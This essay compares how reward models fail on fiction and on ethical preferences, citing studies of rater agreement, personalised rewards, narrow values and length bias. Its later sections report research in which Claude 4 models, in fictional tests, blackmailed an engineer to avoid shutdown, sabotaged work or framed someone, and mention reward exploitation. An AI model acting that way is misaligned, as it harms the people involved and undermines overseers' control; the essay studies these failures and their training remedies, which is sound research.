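Suppose a reward model's score for an act equals the act's true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of one point. If a wrong act is truly four points worse than an acceptable one, the model ranks the two correctly 99.8% of the time. If two acceptable acts differ by half a point, the same model ranks them correctly only 64% of the time.

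Taste also has clear cases and close ones. Hume thought it absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal, but accepted that differing tastes may be equally good when the works are close in quality. Reward models' failures with fiction mostly involve close comparisons between competent texts, so they are evidence about fine moral rankings, such as choosing the kindest of three honest ways to break bad news. They provide little evidence about whether a model can recognise fraud.

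Several of the philosophical arguments are also weaker for negative judgments. Sibley allows that features can rule out an aesthetic description, since a picture made up only of pale pastels can't be garish. He also grants that if a face is described grimly enough, we may have to call it ugly, though he considers such cases rare. In ethics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rebecca Stangl argues that virtues can count for or against an act, while vices always count against it. For example, mercy can make a judge's decision worse if the mercy is unjust, but cruelty never makes a decision better. Similarly, *Why are some moral beliefs perceived to be more objective than others* reports that people see beliefs about bad acts as more objective than beliefs about good ones.

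Among the best options, there may sometimes be no correct ranking to learn. *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified* (2009) argues that even very similar works have qualities that can't be measured against each other, so we have no rational basis for ranking them. That seems too strong for most pairs of stories, but if it holds for some, a model that can't predict the winner in those pairs hasn't failed to learn anything. The same may be true of two equally thoughtful gifts. A model's inability to rank acceptable options is much less comforting when they differ in how many people they help.

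The first of three difficulties specific to the threshold task is that preference pairs don't locate the threshold, because they reveal only differences between scores. Given two ways to cheat a customer, the model will score one higher, but the scores won't show that both are unacceptable. Developers therefore need labels for whether each answer is acceptable, as well as for which is better.

Some thresholds are also blurred or disputed. *Wrongness and permissibility* gives the example of wasting food, which seems wrong, though calling it impermissible sounds pedantic. Whether a doctor may end the life of a terminally ill patient in great pain is also a question about a threshold, and people who have thought about it for years still disagree. On such questions ethics again resembles taste, but the stakes are far higher.

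The third difficulty is optimisation. If the errors in the example above followed a bell curve, about 32 wrong acts in every million would score higher than the true value of an ordinary acceptable act. Training could come to favour those 32, as it did the gibberish stories.

### Judging well and acting well

Some people in online discussions of AI safety think AI systems are already far better at ethics than at art, perhaps because developers have treated ethics as a central problem for much longer. This is an informal impression, but if it is true, another reason might be that many everyday moral questions concern clear wrongs, while nearly every request for a story requires fine choices between acceptable sentences.

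A common reply is that the main danger is a system that might judge correctly what its operator wants, or what is right, and not try to do it, or might behave well only while somebody is checking. Neither problem has an obvious equivalent in fiction, since a model that could recognise a good story would have little reason to hide that ability.

McDowell would resist such a sharp division, at least in people. He holds that someone who sees a situation exactly as a virtuous person does will act as that person would. To a brave person, the danger is in that moment no reason to run at all, rather than a reason that courage outweighs. He thinks someone who does run sees the situation less clearly because of fear. His critics answer that knowledge moves people to act only when combined with a desire.

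Whoever is right about people, the usual way of training language models separates judgment from action, with a reward model judging what another model does. A perfectly accurate reward model would make good behaviour more likely in the situations that training covers, but it wouldn't guarantee that the trained model behaves well for reasons that hold elsewhere. Good judgment is still necessary, because a system that is asked to improve a neighbourhood and sincerely tries will do badly if it has a poor idea of what counts as an improvement.

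## Whether the same failures appear with ethical preferences

Several of the failures found with fiction also appear when models learn ethical or value-laden preferences. People disagree about these questions, reward models predict their choices only moderately well, and finished models give a narrow range of answers. The evidence is less direct than for fiction, because much of it concerns chatbot answers that touch on people's values rather than moral judgments. More hopefully, training on explained principles has stopped some models from acting in plainly wrong ways in situations unlike their training examples.

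### How far people agree

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans judge 350 conversations in which somebody had tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad answer. Each person answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy, and a single "yes" counted as that person rating the conversation unsafe. The researchers removed 19 careless raters, which left 104 judgments of each conversation.

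*GRASP* (2023) measured agreement in these judgments with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works with any number of raters. Within five ethnic groups, alpha ranged from about 0.15 to 0.22. Agreement between members of a group and everyone else was similar, at 0.16 to 0.19, so sorting raters by ethnicity would remove little of the disagreement. In a second dataset, where people in 21 countries judged whether social media posts were offensive, alpha within each world region was between 0.09 and 0.14.

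People agree much more when the question is narrower. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators compared two responses by AI agents that had access to private information, and their kappa was 0.61. In *MoReBench* (2025), two ethics experts decided whether a model's reasoning about a dilemma met a specific written criterion, and kappa was 0.75. The table compares these figures with those from the literary imitation experiment and with one for ordinary chatbot answers from *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026).

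| What people judged | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Which passage is better written | General readers | 0.08 |
| Which passage is better written | Expert readers | 0.41 |
| Whether a post is offensive | Public, by region | 0.09–0.14 |
| Whether a conversation is unsafe | US public, by ethnic group | 0.15–0.22 |
| How good an everyday chatbot answer is | US public | 0.24 |
| Which response is better on privacy | Annotators | 0.61 |
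| Whether reasoning meets a written criterion | Ethics experts | 0.75 |

The agreement statistics aren't identical, so only large differences between them are meaningful. On broad questions about safety and offence, the public agrees about as little as general readers do about prose. This failure therefore also appears with ethical preferences, but its size depends heavily on the question. Even when people agree closely on whether a criterion is met, they may disagree about what to do. For example, two philosophers can agree that an argument mentions the patient's wishes and still disagree about whether the doctor should follow them.

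The largest collection of everyday moral verdicts comes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a quarrel and strangers say who was at fault. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) extracted more than 7 million verdicts from it. The paper also cites earlier work on 32,000 of these dilemmas, which found that people often disagreed. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) gives each of 22,451 posts a consensus score, from 0.5 for an even split to 1 for unanimity.

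As with fiction, such disagreement limits prediction. On a post where commenters split 60-40, even a perfect model matches a randomly chosen commenter only 60% of the time. A test that checks only the majority verdict hides this limit, because a correct prediction counts the same on a 60-40 post as on a 99-1 post. Commenters can also read one another's verdicts before giving their own, which probably makes them agree more than they would if they judged alone.

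People don't always agree with themselves either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) searched PRISM, a large preference dataset, for cases where one person had rated the same answer twice. It found 44 in which the two ratings differed by 15 to 90 points on a 100-point scale. Because the search looked only for gaps of at least 15 points, it shows that such gaps occur but not how common they are.

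### Predicting value-laden choices

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) is probably the best-known test of whether reward models can learn from people with different values. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, talked to 21 language models and rated their answers. They were asked to hold some conversations about their values and some about controversial subjects, so many concern abortion, religion or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

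*PEBS* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reward model on 21,474 preference pairs from this dataset. The model agreed with the choices of 278 new people 64% of the time. A version one fourteenth the size, trained on the same labels, did only about three percentage points worse.

Whether 64% is a poor result depends on how often people agree with one another, which is hard to measure in PRISM because most prompts have only one rater. Broukhim and colleagues cite another dataset in which two raters agreed on 63% of labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. By the same reasoning as for readers of fiction, a perfect model would match a single rater between 63% and 75% of the time. If PRISM's raters are similar, the reward model could be close to the best possible result or more than ten points below it.

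Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model on Community Alignment, a dataset of choices between chatbot answers written to express different values. The model got 64% of pairs right, and 67% after the researchers fitted it to the raters' choices. Both figures fall between the 53% that Skywork's models of this size scored on competent creative writing and the 90% they scored on pairs matching a famous author's writing with a chatbot's. The comparison is only loose, because the raters and the methods of choosing pairs differed. A direct comparison would have the same people judge both stories and dilemmas and would test the same models on both, which none of the studies described here does.

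### Disagreement that personal scores don't capture

The main purpose of Eldagla and colleagues' experiment was to see whether a reward model could learn what individual people value. They split each person's reward into a part that everyone shares and a part of their own:

reward(person, text) = features of the text × (shared weights + personal weights)

If people disagree because they hold different values, a model with personal weights for each rater should predict their choices better. The study had 200 English-speaking raters, who judged a median of 225 pairs each. Setting all the personal weights to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For people the model hadn't seen before, learning personal weights from five choices made predictions worse by about one point. Personal weights gave no reliable benefit on the PRISM dataset either, though it has far fewer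 choices per person.

The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. Eldagla and colleagues created artificial users who had opposite preferences on 37% of the pairs they judged. Shared weights alone predicted 52% of these users' choices, and adding personal weights raised this to 91%. When the researchers added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

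The null result is hard to interpret because real raters may have weaker preferences, or preferences that change from one topic to the next. The features also came from a reward model already trained on other people's preferences, and that training could have discarded some information about values. But the result is evidence against the idea that each rater has fixed values that a personalised score could recover from a couple of hundred choices. Prolific's attempts to predict individual choices between chatbot answers had similar results.

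Some disagreement clearly follows people's convictions. PRISM contains a cluster of near-identical questions about whether God exists, asked by seven religious and seven irreligious people. The paper reports that preferences still differ when the prompt is the same.

Pooling such people's preferences causes the problems that the literary examples suggest. The most popular model in PRISM's representative US sample was a given participant's first choice at most 45% of the time, even though participants compared it with only three others. The choice of raters mattered too. When the researchers let 100 white Americans choose the model, people who weren't white were worse off than when a representative 100 chose it. The average result for the whole population was slightly better, however, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white panel.

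A reward model's values also come partly from the language model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared how highly ten leading reward models, built on either Gemma or Llama, ranked words connected with different moral concepts. The rankings differed between the two families. Even a developer who collects labels carefully may therefore end up with a reward model whose leanings no rater expressed.

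### Clear wrongs and fine reasoning

If reward models struggle mainly with fine comparisons, they should be better at recognising harm than at ranking decent answers. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) found a similar pattern. Reward models did worse when they had to distinguish finer degrees of a quality, but their performance on harmlessness held up at both levels of difficulty.

MoReBench also seems to show such a gap. It contains 1,000 dilemmas, from whether to eat a friend's unappetising dinner to whether an AI system should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging reasoning about these dilemmas, each weighted from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert reviewed the criteria for each dilemma. A model then judged which criteria each tested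 model's written reasoning met.

| Kind of criterion | Average of 14 models | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids harmful or illegal advice | 81% | 85% | 80% |
| Reasons clearly | 54% | 60% | 34% |
| Identifies what matters | 53% | 56% | 32% |
| Gives helpful guidance | 50% | 68% | 29% |
| Weighs considerations against each other | 48% | 52% | 27% |

The gap between the first row and the others is less informative than it appears. A model satisfies a negative criterion by not doing something, so reasoning that offers little advice can score well on harmlessness. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80% on harmlessness despite being far below average on the other four kinds of criterion. The benchmark also grades reasoning, so it doesn't measure whether a model would predict people's verdicts or recognise the better of two good answers.

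Experts can write down a good deal about moral reasoning without first agreeing on the answer. In a check on 30 dilemmas, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions, and both sides scored about the same on the criteria (0.53 and 0.55). Rubrics for stories don't separate reasoning from conclusion in this way, because readers judge the writing itself. But a rubric that accepts either conclusion can't be used to choose between them, so that choice has to be made some other way.

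MoReBench reports no clear relation between a model's moral reasoning score and its popularity on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. If moral reasoning really is unrelated to popularity, developers can't expect to improve it by training on votes. But the comparison covered only about 14 models, so it could easily have missed a moderate relation. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

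### Experts and popular advice

Expert and general readers disagreed about prose, and something similar happens with safety. In DICES, an in-house expert labelled each conversation and a panel of five others checked the label. The expert's label differed from the crowd's majority verdict in 34% of conversations. The expert called the conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%.

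That pattern suggests the two groups may partly have used different thresholds. They might rank the conversations in much the same order, with experts becoming concerned at a lower threshold than most of the public. If so, some of the disagreement would disappear if a conversation counted as unsafe when, say, a third of the crowd objected. The experts had also written the guidelines that raters follow, which cover matters such as endorsing a brand, so their labels are a better guide to company policy than to moral wisdom.

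People may also think highly of a model's moral advice even if it isn't good. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion and colleagues, 2025), Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column.

This is good evidence of how the advice comes across, but much weaker evidence that GPT-4o judges cases better than a professional ethicist. General readers' preference for chatbot prose likewise didn't show that it was better written. A fluent, considerate tone could raise all four ratings. Advice also has consequences that a reader can't see. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) cites evidence that sycophantic advice makes people less willing to repair their conflicts, so advice that a user likes may leave the other person in the quarrel worse off. A stronger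 test would have other ethicists judge the answers without knowing who wrote them, and would follow up on what people did after taking the advice.

### A narrow range of values

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the values in models' answers with the values people choose. They surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India about everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel. For each request, people chose among four answers. Two were meant to express opposite values, a third was meant to balance them, and the fourth was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B.

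The analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular and rational values. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, such as autonomy and diversity. In English, the scores of all 21 models tested fell almost entirely in the secular and self-expressive corner. Only 41% of people's scores fell in the region the models covered.

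The figures probably exaggerate how much people differ. Each person saw 20 requests, about 14 of which concerned these two dimensions. The main analysis left out every case where someone chose Llama's default answer, which Americans did 61% of the time. That leaves five or six choices to place a typical American on two scales. People picking at random among the other three answers would be near the middle on average, but any one of them could easily land in a corner. Each model's position is an average over all the requests.

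But chance can't explain why the models all lean the same way. Narrow answers can also be well liked, as the default answer was here and the finished models' stories were in fiction. A majority of people chose the default in three of the five countries, though only 35% did in India. The narrowing appears in ethics as it does in fiction, but its cause is still unknown. Zhang and colleagues tested no base models, so their study can't show how much of the narrowness comes from preference training.

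The same remedy works to some extent. When the researchers sampled four answers separately, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases, and at least one expressed survival values in 30%. When they asked one model for four answers that represent diverse values, these figures rose to 60% and 53%. The models can evidently express these values but rarely do by default, much as they can avoid the name Elara when a prompt asks for several stories.

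Training on answers that are too similar also limits what a reward model can learn. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the more traditional of PRISM's answers, then trained Llama models on those choices. They did the same for each of the other three values. The trained models barely changed, because the answers hardly differed in their values. When trained on a more varied set of answers, the models beat their original versions on the chosen value in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. A religious rater who sees four secular answers can't choose the kind of answer they prefer, and neither can a poet who sees only weak drafts.

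### Length, tone and names

Surface features influence people's ratings of value-laden answers too. In PRISM, longer answers and answers that ended with a question got higher scores. Answers with phrases like "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" got lower scores, and refusals scored lower still. All the features tested together explained only about 6% of the variation in scores. Broukhim and colleagues had people re-rate some of PRISM's less controversial conversations, and also found higher ratings for longer answers and for whichever answer came second. Some of the preference for length may be reasonable, since longer answers can be more helpful. But a reward model trained on these ratings could learn to favour length whether or not it helps.

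Length also affects rubric scores, because longer reasoning has more chances to mention something on MoReBench's list. In several model families, the smaller models reasoned at greater length and outscored the largest. When the researchers divided the scores by length, the largest model came first in most families. Neither ranking is obviously right, since padding can raise the uncorrected score and saying the same things in half the words doubles the corrected one.

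The language of a question can also change models' answers, just as nonsense phrases shifted GPT models' ratings of arguments. Some models that gave secular and self-expressive answers in English moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. They may have been adjusting sensibly to the likely reader, or just reflecting the Hindi text they were trained on.

A clearer fault appeared when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional scenario where it could sabotage cancer research. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, though the name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that under another name the model stops acting as the character it learned in safety training and portrays the kind of AI it knows from science fiction.

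### Rewarding a good argument

*Consistency Is Not Validity* reports the closest parallel to overoptimisation. The paper trained a model on dilemmas from public-domain novels, assigning it one of five ethical frameworks and rewarding it for the quality of its moral arguments. The trained model committed to verdicts more readily and held to them more firmly. It also accepted the user's framing of a situation more often, and its accuracy fell on MORABLES, a test that asks for the moral of a fable.

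The reward encouraged the model to argue well for whatever framework it was given, which also taught it a single confident way of speaking. The paper warns that the method could produce persuasive excuses for a verdict chosen in advance, and the researchers decided not to release the models. As with the writing model that learned to praise its own work, training strengthened something that usually accompanies quality without improving the quality itself.

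This is only one result, and the tests make their own judgments about which answers are correct. MORABLES, for example, accepts a single moral for each fable, although many fables support several. But the fall in accuracy and the greater deference to users are both changes for the worse, and developers who measured only decisiveness and consistency would have thought the training had worked.

### Teaching the reasons

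*Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, addresses a more serious failure. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a competitor's work or framed someone for a crime. The obvious remedy was to train on similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in these tests after different kinds of training.

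| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | | 19% |

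The examples in the second and third rows show an AI making the same choice, but the AI in the third row is more likely to explain it in terms of values. These explanations mattered far more than the good behaviour alone.

In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma and the model has nothing to gain, but training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test raised the test score but did not improve results on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained that way, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

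When the researchers used Anthropic's reward model to select training examples, the results were worse than when they used a language model simply to check whether the AI had behaved well. They think the reward model was poor at judging appropriate behaviour in this setting. Most of Claude's safety training at the time had consisted of ordinary chats, so this looks like the same failure to generalise that the literary reward models showed on new kinds of text.

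Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than showing good behaviour. But the last row of the table shows that adding advice isn't enough, so copying the method superficially is risky. In the final rewrite, Claude revised each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic explains how Claude should act and why. This may improve other things besides an answer's reasons, such as its honesty or its attention to the people affected. An experiment that kept the advice fixed and replaced good reasons with poor ones would separate the effect of the reasons from that of the other improvements.

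The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers caution that their tests cover a limited set of situations, and that these methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward.

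Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early experiments with a similar idea, in which a model read documents about aligned or misaligned AIs partway through training. The misaligned documents made behaviour worse in situations like those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic chats and tasks, the kind of document made little difference. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

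These findings can all be true. Anthropic's documents described the character its model would later play, and the researchers tried many versions and kept those that worked best. OpenAI used documents from another research team and trained its model differently afterward. "Often" also allows for exceptions, and *Teaching Claude Why* itself reports a method that failed to carry over alongside several that did. The evidence suggests that explained principles can carry over to new situations, but not that they reliably do.

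Anthropic and OpenAI both now depend on this to some extent. *Claude's new constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, replaced a list of separate principles with explanations, but kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises its guidance around five values, including honesty and care, within firm boundaries. OpenAI argues that more capable models need judgment in cases their instructions don't cover, much as McDowell argued about people. It also says it is exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

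Using firm rules for the gravest cases and explanations for the rest fits the difference between avoiding clear wrongs and choosing among acceptable acts. But the best evidence that explanations help comes from blackmail, sabotage and false accusations, which are clear wrongs. These studies did not test whether explanations also help a model choose the kindest of three honest ways to break bad news. To find out, researchers could train two models on the same advice, one with the reasons and one without. People with relevant experience, such as nurses or mediators, would then compare the models' answers to difficult but harmless personal questions without knowing which model wrote them. The same experiment would work for fiction, with editors' explained choices in place of ethical advice.
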